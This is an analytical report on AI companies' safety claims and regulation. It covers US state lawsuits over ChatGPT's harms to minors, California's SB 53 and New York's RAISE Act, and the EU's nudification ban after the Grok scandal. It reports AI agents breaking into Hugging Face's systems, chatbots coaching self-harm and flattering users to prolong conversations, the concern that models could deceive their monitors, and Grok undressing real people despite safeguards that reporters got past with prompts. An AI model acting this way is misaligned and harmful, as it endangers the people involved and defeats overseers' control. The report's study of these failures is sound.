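Within two weeks, news reports revealed that a far larger group was investigating. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, reported that New York had served a subpoena for records on advertising, user engagement, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and internal policies. OpenAI had filed for a stock market listing days earlier. ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026) reported that the company promised to respond "constructively" and pointed to its age prediction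 system and parental tools. The subpoena matters more than the earlier letters because OpenAI has to answer it, and the answers may include internal test results.

On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and has coached people to harm themselves or others. Fortune reports that they also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. This accusation challenges a safety claim more directly than the allegations about harmful conversations do, because the states can check the claim against the company's records.

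The states want money and better protection for children. They also want the courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, according to Reuters, as cited by Newsroom America. It is hard to see how a judge would supervise such an order, or how a finding that OpenAI misled consumers about a chatbot would justify it.

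OpenAI says that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, that under-18s need a parent's permission, and that its version for teenagers reduces exposure to self-harm, violence and sexual content. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. This average is weak evidence about the users at issue in the suits. If 95% of teenagers spent five minutes a day on ChatGPT and the other 5% spent three hours, the average would still be under 14 minutes.

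### Three statements and the facts alleged against them

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) sets OpenAI's marketing beside evidence that the state says contradicts it. News From The States reports that the complaint's first page shows "Built with safety in mind", a phrase from OpenAI's parental controls page. The state responds, "Not so." Everything in the right-hand column below is an allegation.

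| What OpenAI said | What Florida alleges |
|---|---|
| Its parental controls are "Built with safety in mind" | The free version does not check age. The controls work only if a family links its accounts, alerts come only in limited situations, and parents cannot see what a child has told ChatGPT |
| ChatGPT can help people manage their health (social media posts) | In one study, people using AI misdiagnosed conditions as often as people without it. A Texas teenager died after ChatGPT told him that he could safely combine two drugs |
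| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI designed ChatGPT to agree with users and prolong conversations, because this produces training data and subscriptions |

The statement about OpenAI's mission will probably be the hardest to challenge, since courts tend to treat such general language as puffery. Florida's evidence about design may still support a separate claim that the product is unfair to consumers.

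The health claim is more specific, and the law presumes that health claims matter to buyers. Florida objects that the advertisements do not mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes. OpenAI warns users of this in ChatGPT itself, so the argument resembles the one over Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", where the warnings reached drivers more reliably than buyers. But the posts do not promise accurate diagnosis, so the state has to show that a reasonable reader would think they do. The study is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it tested several companies' models and newer ones may do better or worse.

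OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, after two events that Florida cites to show that ChatGPT is dangerous for teenagers. Adam Raine had died months earlier, and in August campaigners from the Center for Countering Digital Hate had published tests in which ChatGPT gave researchers posing as teenagers detailed advice on drugs and self-harm. Both events are relevant to what OpenAI knew, but they cannot show that controls introduced later do not work. The optional linking of accounts and the lack of age checks are better evidence, because Florida describes them as the situation in June 2026, after the controls were introduced.

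OpenAI's reply does not fully answer that allegation. Florida complains that nobody verifies the age a user gives, while the company says it has built age prediction, which estimates a user's age from how they use the product. Both statements could be true. Unlike parents, OpenAI is in a position to determine how often the system mistakes a 14-year-old for an adult.

The October suits have the same problem with dates. Fortune notes that all of their allegations may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens. The watchdog group Common Sense Media tested that product and said in October that some of its protections did not work as intended. Those tests covered the version OpenAI was promoting at the time, so they are more relevant to its current claims than anything from 2025.

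A larger difference between these suits and the case against Meta is the evidence. Haugen supplied Meta's own research, so the states could compare what the company said with what it knew. Florida's account of ChatGPT's dangers relies mostly on published studies, news reports and other people's lawsuits. These sources may show that OpenAI's statements were wrong, which can be enough under deception law. They are much weaker evidence that OpenAI knew the statements were wrong, which a jury would probably punish more heavily. The 42-state subpoena could provide evidence of what OpenAI knew.

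Misleading claims were not the only reason for the suits. Florida acted after two shootings and several deaths, and would probably have looked for a way to sue even if OpenAI had said nothing about safety. Its attorney general used deception law because it was available.

### What lawsuits can and cannot do

The table gives the lag between each exposure and the official responses that came after it.

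| Exposure | Official response | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Haugen's documents, September 2021 | States sue Meta | 25 months |
| | Meta settles with the states | 59 months |
| Garcia's suit against Character.AI, October 2024 | California enacts SB 243 | 12 months |
| Meta's chatbot rules, August 2025 | 44 attorneys general write to AI companies | 11 days |
| | FTC orders seven companies to answer questions | 4 weeks |
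| Raine's suit against OpenAI, August 2025 | Florida sues OpenAI | 9 months |
| | Eight more states sue OpenAI | Almost 14 months |

The Meta litigation achieved things that Congress did not. Meta must limit teenagers' time on its apps, pay at least $12 billion and accept an auditor. The states also questioned the head of Instagram in front of a jury about his public safety claims. The order also prohibits further misleading statements. These were already illegal, but the states can now go straight back to the same judge instead of starting a new case.

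These results came late. A child who was 13 when the Journal published Haugen's documents will be 18 by the time Meta has to finish changing its apps. Delay is a greater problem with chatbots, which change every few months. The states' case against Meta took 34 months from complaint to settlement. At that pace, the October suits against OpenAI would end in August 2029, and the courts would be examining a version of the product that had been replaced years earlier.

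A lawsuit also binds only the company that loses or settles. SB 243 requires much less than the Meta settlement does, but it applies to every companion chatbot offered in California. The settlement's conditional terms are meant to reach other companies too, but they give Meta mixed incentives. Meta would owe nearly $5 billion more if its competitors accepted similar restrictions, but until they do, teenagers who reach their two hours on Instagram can open a competitor's app. Meta quickly urged other companies to adopt similar measures, which suggests that it worries more about losing users than about the extra payment.

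Most of these cases, except New Mexico's, end without a ruling on whether the company misled anyone. According to JURIST, the other states' agreement with Meta expressly sets no legal standard of care outside the places that signed it, so a parent elsewhere cannot use it to show what a careful company should do. The privacy group EPIC notes in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that thousands of individuals and school districts are still suing. They will have to prove for themselves what Meta knew.

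Litigation may still make legislation more likely, because a company that faces restrictions has a reason to want its rivals restricted too. OpenAI responded to the October suits by calling for state policies that cover the whole AI industry, "not just one company". Such policies would apply to companies that the lawsuits don't reach, but a company can support a general rule while lobbying to keep it weak.

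## OpenAI's broken promises and California's frontier AI law

The states that sued Meta and OpenAI over children's safety used consumer protection laws. In 2024, journalists and former OpenAI staff exposed a different kind of misleading claim, about how the company ran its safety work. Deception law applies poorly to such claims because few customers choose a chatbot based on its maker's research budget. SB 53, which California passed in September 2025, covers some of these claims, although most of its provisions have other origins. California's attorney general based his November 2026 suit against OpenAI on older laws.

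### The promise of a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Days later, after OpenAI had dissolved the team, Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team in reporting that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests for processors and that the team's share never came close to 20%.

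Outsiders could not check the promise or the report because OpenAI published neither its total computing capacity nor the team's share. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, since it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's capacity doubled every year (an illustrative rate), a fifth of the 2023 total would fall to 10% of capacity after one year, 5% after two and little more than 1% after four.

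In July 2024 five senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the commitment. Altman replied publicly that, as the company had said the year before, it was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. His version differed from the original commitment. It applied to a larger total, but "safety efforts" can include routine product testing that OpenAI would have done anyway.

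### The exit agreements

In the week of the resignations, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, a stake they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

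Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI power over former employees' equity. Chief executives sign many papers they have not read closely, so the signature does not prove he knew about the clause. Within days, OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises.

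The agreements silenced the people best placed to contradict OpenAI's other safety claims. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks they worried about involved no illegal conduct. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements unlawfully discouraged staff from going to regulators. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to do so.

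### What the directors heard

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within a week, and most of the directors who had removed him left. In May 2024, Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said on a podcast that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

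*The Optimist* (2025), a later book by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes one such occasion. Altman told directors that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the records, she found approval for only one. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without that board's approval. Microsoft denied this, then confirmed it after the article appeared.

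Bret Taylor, who became OpenAI's chairman after the dispute, replied to Toner by citing an outside law firm's review. According to OpenAI's summary, the review found that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The chief executive may still have misinformed the board about safety, since a board can dismiss an executive it no longer trusts without fearing any particular product. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders cannot compare the review's findings with Toner's examples.

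### A bill older than the scandal

Senator Scott Wiener had introduced California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before these disclosures, and it already protected whistleblowers. The disclosures therefore did not prompt the bill, but they gave its supporters new arguments. When OpenAI opposed the bill that August, Kokotajlo and another former employee, William Saunders, wrote to California's leaders that they had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI safely and honestly.

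Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how they were used, and might give the public "a false sense of security". He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and appointed a group of academics, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to advise on a replacement.

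Wiener began again in early 2025 with SB 53, a narrower bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. He added the duties to publish in July, after the Working Group had reported, and attributed them to the group's recommendations in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The California Governor's Office (2025) gave the same explanation when Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, 16 months after the disclosures.

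### How SB 53 works

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The fullest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The state does not tell these companies how safe a model must be. It makes them write their own rules and then holds them to those rules:

1. The company publishes a safety framework. It must explain how the company identifies catastrophic risks, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects its models from theft.
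2. The company must follow the framework. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.
3. With each new frontier model, it publishes a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results.
4. About every three months, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally.
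5. It reports a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
6. It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework.

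Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking these rules. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but they do not need a framework.

The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. It covers cases where a model could foreseeably contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers would not usually be a claim about catastrophic risk under this definition.

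The ban on misleading statements exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A statement must meet both conditions, so an executive's sincere belief is not enough if the company's own tests contradict it. The exception seems sensible because experts disagree about how to measure AI risk. But it requires the state to examine what the company knew, and the company holds most of that evidence.

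### Which provisions answer the disclosures

The committee's analysis of SB 53 runs to 29 pages and does not mention OpenAI's exit agreements, its computing promise or its board. It compares the new reports with what tobacco companies hid about cancer, an analogy taken from the Working Group. The official record therefore gives little direct evidence that the OpenAI disclosures shaped the law. The text offers some indirect evidence:

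| SB 53 provision | Link to the 2024 disclosures | Other origin |
|---|---|---|
| Developers may not use contracts or policies to stop certain employees reporting catastrophic risks to authorities | Close: it addresses the danger exposed by the exit agreements | SB 1047 protected whistleblowers before the agreements became public |
| Staff can raise concerns anonymously, and directors see the reports every quarter | Close: directors no longer depend on the chief executive for this information | The Working Group recommended better channels for reporting |
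| Companies must follow their published frameworks | Partial: it makes some safety promises binding | SB 1047's safety protocols, and policies that companies already published |
| No misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Partial | The Working Group's principle of "trust, but verify" |
| Incident reports | None | The Working Group's model of adverse event reporting |
| Public computing cluster | None | SB 1047 |

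The whistleblower rules are the strongest case for influence. The Working Group noted that releasing a model in breach of a company's own safety policy may not break any law, so existing protections might not cover an employee who reports it. *A Right to Warn* had made a similar argument a year earlier. The connection was more open in Congress, where Senator Chuck Grassley questioned OpenAI about its agreements in August 2024 and introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025. Congress had not passed the bill when California acted.

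Even these rules would have offered only partial protection in 2024. They protect reports to authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not criticism in the press, which is how the public learned of the agreements. They cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, and a late amendment removed contractors. Outside testers, who often see a model before anyone else outside the company, are therefore unprotected. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how such changes narrowed eligibility. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists contractors among those protected, but according to the committee's analysis, the final amendments excluded them.

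The law would probably not have covered the computing promise. Its ban on false statements would not apply if OpenAI meant the promise when it made it. The law also requires a company to follow its framework, but that duty covers only the promises the company chose to include. A company could announce a generous research budget in a blog post, leave it out of the framework, and not be bound by it.

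Some of SB 53 wrote existing practice into law. Anthropic, which supported the bill, told the committee that it and many competitors already published such documents. It also warned that without a legal duty, competition might lead companies to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". The disclosures about OpenAI made this warning more credible, since it had already failed to keep a voluntary commitment.

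### What the legislature removed

SB 53 became weaker as it moved through the legislature. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this to lobbying by the technology industry. The amendments of 5 September 2025 removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

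The table compares the two Californian bills with New York's RAISE Act in its current form.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act (takes effect January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | Safety protocol and shutdown capability before training | Company's own published framework | Company's own published framework |
| Power to block a release | Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None |
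| Independent audit | Every year | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of $50 million for a first offence and $150 million for a later one involving a model trained with $500 million of computing power. SB 53 allows $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for the law's full duties, earns $1 million in about 18 hours. Safeguards can cost far more than the penalty. OpenAI told Fortune in 2026 that stricter security for testing and training its models had required "substantial engineering work".

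The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations told the committee that even the lower figure, $1 million, was excessive for "a possible paperwork error". But $1 million is the maximum, and the penalty depends on how serious the violation is. The groups also asked for at least 60 days to correct a breach before any penalty. Such a grace period would have suited late documents better than missing safeguards, because a company could have released a risky model without a safeguard, added the safeguard two months later and paid nothing.

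Beyond any penalties, an official finding that a company broke its own safety rules could alarm its customers, insurers and investors. But someone has to make that finding, and SB 53 provides for no independent auditor and no agency that routinely checks whether companies follow their frameworks.

### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version, as the Future of Privacy Forum describes it, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it, and the result is much closer to SB 53. New York dropped the ban, cut the penalties by 90% and adopted California's revenue threshold. It kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents and, unlike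 California, set up an office within its financial regulator to oversee developers.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are so alike that a scandal at one company is unlikely to be their main cause. Both drew on SB 1047, and the final amendments to the RAISE Act drew on SB 53. The comparison can't rule out an effect of the disclosures, because legislators in both states read the same news about OpenAI. But it suggests that the laws' content came mostly from a bill written before the scandal and from negotiation with the industry after it.

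### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public test of SB 53 came less than six weeks after it took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sorts models by how much they could contribute to severe harm. Altman called GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI was more guarded in the system card, the safety report published with the model, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but was treating it as "high".

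Days later the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards for models with "high" cyber capability. These safeguards are meant to prevent misalignment, in which a model works against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving its supervisors or hiding what it can do. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

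OpenAI replied that its framework did not require the extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the system card had clarified that the safeguards applied only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and its internal safety advisers had found that the model lacked such autonomy.

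The Midas Project answered that an earlier and less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI had admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. The group also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

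SB 53 offers the attorney general three ways to approach the dispute:

- **Failure to follow the framework.** The state would have to show that the framework required the safeguards and that OpenAI had not applied them. The good-faith exception does not help OpenAI here, because it covers only statements.
- **An unannounced change.** If the system card in effect added a new condition to the framework, OpenAI had to publish the modified framework, with its reasons, within 30 days.
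- **A misleading statement.** OpenAI has said it is "confident" that it complies with SB 53. Here the exception matters, and an honest and reasonable reading of an unclear sentence would probably be a good defence.

OpenAI's argument that the wording was ambiguous is therefore a stronger defense against the accusation that it misled people than against the accusation that it broke its own rule. OpenAI wrote the rule, and courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. It is unknown whether a court would treat a safety framework the same way. If it did not, companies would benefit from vague wording, because they could decide what it meant after each release.

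The difficulty of measuring the model's autonomy was also a reason to apply the safeguards. OpenAI treated the model as "high" for cybersecurity without definitive evidence, but it did not extend the same caution to autonomy. Still, nobody has shown that the missing safeguards caused any harm, and the allegation comes from an advocacy group without access to OpenAI's internal systems.

In July 2026, Fortune reported that experts were again asking whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment for models used widely inside the company.

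### A simpler allegation in September

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet SB 53's requirements. In it, OpenAI says it will assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It will assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and the tier will determine the safeguards.

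In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released three models since May without publishing a tier for any of them. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed them under its older Preparedness Framework, which the group said does not cover loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied, and described the newer framework as explaining how its practices match legal requirements.

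Anyone can check this allegation by reading three system cards, whereas the February allegation depends on the meaning of a sentence and the results of private tests. SB 53 requires a company to publish, with each new frontier model, a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework and their results. OpenAI might reply that it assigned the tiers internally and never promised to publish them, but the summaries should still be in the reports. If OpenAI did not make the assessments at all, it broke the framework.

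The overlap between the two documents also complicates the February case. If only the May document counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the company could argue that the Preparedness Framework was never legally binding. It would then have to explain which framework it was following between January, when the duty began, and May.

### What the attorney general has done since

In February a spokesperson for California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Nolan that the office was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026, ten months after the allegation, Bonta had announced no penalty or lawsuit over GPT-5.3-Codex. His office may be investigating privately, or it may have decided that a disputed sentence is a poor basis for a first case because a loss would weaken the law in later cases.

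Bonta has also pursued OpenAI on other grounds. In September he opened a formal investigation after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and at the end of the month he demanded documents. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reports that the department was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law.

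SB 53's reporting duty was of little use in that investigation. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said that the break-in did not reach the law's threshold. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. The law also covers models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, but not during tests designed to provoke that behaviour. The legislature's amendments of September 2025 had limited some categories of incident to those that caused actual harm, which removed part of the early warning the law might have given.

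In August 2026, OpenAI proposed widening SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The proposal would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but it would not restore the audits or the higher penalty.

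On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, and that it failed to comply with its own internal policies. SB 53 was written to punish much the same conduct, but the complaint's title page lists only the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 may still play a part in the case.

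The state's choice of older laws is understandable, because under nuisance law a court can order OpenAI to remove a danger, while SB 53 provides for fines that would barely affect a company of its size. The complaint also shows how much the state depends on OpenAI for evidence. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports Bonta's claim that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. SB 1047 would have required a yearly independent audit, which might have given him a record to request.

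The attorney general also has leverage over OpenAI that he lacks over most developers, because a charity controls the company and he supervises charities in California. OpenAI needed his cooperation to reorganise, and in October 2025, after an investigation lasting a year and a half, he allowed it to do so in return for concessions. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) says that the concessions ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

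## Grok's sexualised images and the European ban on nudification apps

California passed SB 53 sixteen months after the disclosures about OpenAI. The European Union (EU) took about six months to ban "nudification" tools, AI systems that turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude. The ban followed a scandal over Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI made the safety claim in this case in January 2026, when it announced that it had stopped Grok from undressing real people. Outside testers soon found that Grok still undressed them on its own app and website. By then, regulators and legislators had begun to respond to the images themselves.

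### What Grok produced

In late December 2025, users of X, Musk's social network, began asking Grok's account there to edit other people's photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes requests to remove the clothes of women and children, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses. Grok posted the results in public. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate separately estimated that it had shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Eunews gives the Center's total as 3 million images in eleven days, or about 190 a minute, and adds that some 20,000 depicted child sexual abuse.

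X first put the responsibility on users. According to Zeale, it warned on 4 January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, although xAI also acknowledged "lapses in safeguards". On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that people could still generate pictures in the separate Grok app without a subscription. Paying customers are in theory easier to identify, but experts, regulators and victims told Fortune that the restriction did not solve the problem.

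xAI made the stronger claim on 14 January. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images* quotes the company as saying it had "implemented technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. The measures applied to paying subscribers too. The company also said it would block the generation of such images where they are illegal.

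### Testing the January restrictions

Several groups checked what Grok would still do:

| Tester | Date | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, a European non-profit | 25 December to 1 January | Sampled 20,000 images made by Grok's account on X | About half showed people in minimal clothing, mostly women |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | Measured the account's images again | Under 10% did |
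| The Guardian | Mid-January | Uploaded photos of clothed women to Grok Imagine, xAI's image tool, and asked for bikinis | Grok made short videos of the women undressing |
| Reuters | Published 3 February | Nine reporters asked for sexualised images, warning that the subjects did not consent | Grok still produced some |

The fall from half to under 10% shows a real improvement on X. But AI Forensics took its second measurement no later than the day of the announcement, so the new measures can't explain much of the fall. The subscription requirement, or changes xAI had not announced, probably explain more of it.

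AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that Grok could produce far more explicit images on its website and app than on X. An overwhelming majority of the user-made Grok content that the group analysed in mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity, according to Euronews (2026). In a Guardian test described by LBC, reporters asked only for bikinis, but the tool produced more explicit images than they requested. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that an explicit warning about consent did not reliably stop Grok from producing sexualised images. Some of the prompts described the subjects as abuse victims, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*.

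When reporters get a safeguard to fail using prompts they chose, they disprove any claim by the company to have prevented that output, but they don't show how often the safeguard fails for ordinary users.

It is less clear whether the company claimed that much. Its statement referred to "the Grok account" on X, and the worst results came from other versions of Grok. The statement may have been close to true and still misleading, because it left out the products where people could get the same images or worse. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarised the change as a worldwide block on altered images of real people in revealing clothing, and a worried parent could easily have understood the statement the same way.

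X said its restrictions added "an extra layer of protection". According to Futurism, Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI on 15 January over deepfakes of herself, and the company countersued, alleging that she had broken its terms of service.

### Inquiries and threats to block Grok

The European Commission had announced an inquiry by 7 January, and Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened its own in the week of 12 January. Both inquiries began before the company claimed to have fixed the problem. Both bodies were still formally investigating X and xAI in mid-March, according to Bloomberg's *EU moves to ban AI that creates nonconsensual sexual images* (2026).

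Several governments threatened to suspend X or Grok. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January, and California's attorney general opened an investigation of xAI the same month. In addition to an inquiry, the British government is legislating against nudification tools and bringing chatbots under its online safety rules, according to Digital Watch. The Next Web reported that the government planned to have a ban by the end of 2026.

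The Commission already had some power over X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. At the end of 2025 it fined X €120 million for offences that included denying researchers access to public data, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*. Outside testers need such data to check a claim like the one X made in mid-January 2026.

### How the ban entered the Digital Omnibus

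On 19 November 2025, weeks before the scandal, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, amendments meant to make the EU's AI Act easier for companies to follow. It did not ban nudification. On 15 January 2026, 57 members of the European Parliament, from the centre-right to the far left, asked the Commission to prohibit nudification apps under the AI Act, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). The Act already had a list of forbidden practices, which the Commission is supposed to review.

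Legislators put the ban into the Omnibus instead. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban* reported that France and Spain pressed for it in the Council, where national governments negotiate, with support from Germany and Slovakia. A Belgian minister also backed the so-called "Grok amendment". The Greens proposed the ban in Parliament, and Greens/EFA's *AI ‘nudifier ban’ will protect women and children in EU* says they "had to push hard against Conservatives". But Parliament adopted its negotiating position, including the ban, by 569 votes to 45, according to European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

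| Step | Date in 2026 | Days since AI Forensics' first report |
|---|---|---|
| 57 members of Parliament call for a ban | 15 January | 10 |
| Council adds a ban to its position | 13 March | 67 |
| Council and Parliament agree on a text | 7 May | 122 |
| EU adopts the regulation | 8 July | 184 |
| Regulation enters into force | 27 July | 203 |
| Ban applies | 2 December | 331 |

### What the law forbids

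The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. A company may not put a system on the EU market in either of two cases:

1. The company intends the system to make such material.
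2. People can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without significant technical changes, and the company lacks reasonable safeguards that reliably prevent this and correct reported misuse.

The second case is the relevant one for Grok because xAI can say it never meant its chatbot to undress people. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. Users of an AI system break the law only if they use it in order to make the forbidden material.

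The ban does not cover much of what caused the outcry in January. The regulation excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no explicit activity, so an edited photograph of a woman in an ordinary bikini would not normally be banned. On this point, X's voluntary promise went further than the law. A narrower rule is easier to defend in court, and a wider one might have applied to swimwear shops that let customers try on clothes virtually. But a woman whose colleagues share a fake bikini picture of her will have to rely on other laws.

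Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce most of the ban, while the Commission's AI Office supervises AI built into the largest platforms, such as Grok in X. The office can also fine a company for giving misleading answers to its questions. If a company offers to fix a problem, the office can make that commitment binding, and it can reopen the case if the company breaks the commitment or used misleading information to get it accepted. X faced neither risk under the AI Act for its announcement of 14 January.

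### The duties that the same law postponed

The Omnibus also delayed the AI Act's main duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure, where a faulty system could deprive someone of a job or their liberty. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The law also relaxed the duty to train staff who use AI, and gave providers of existing image and text generators four more months to mark their output as artificial.

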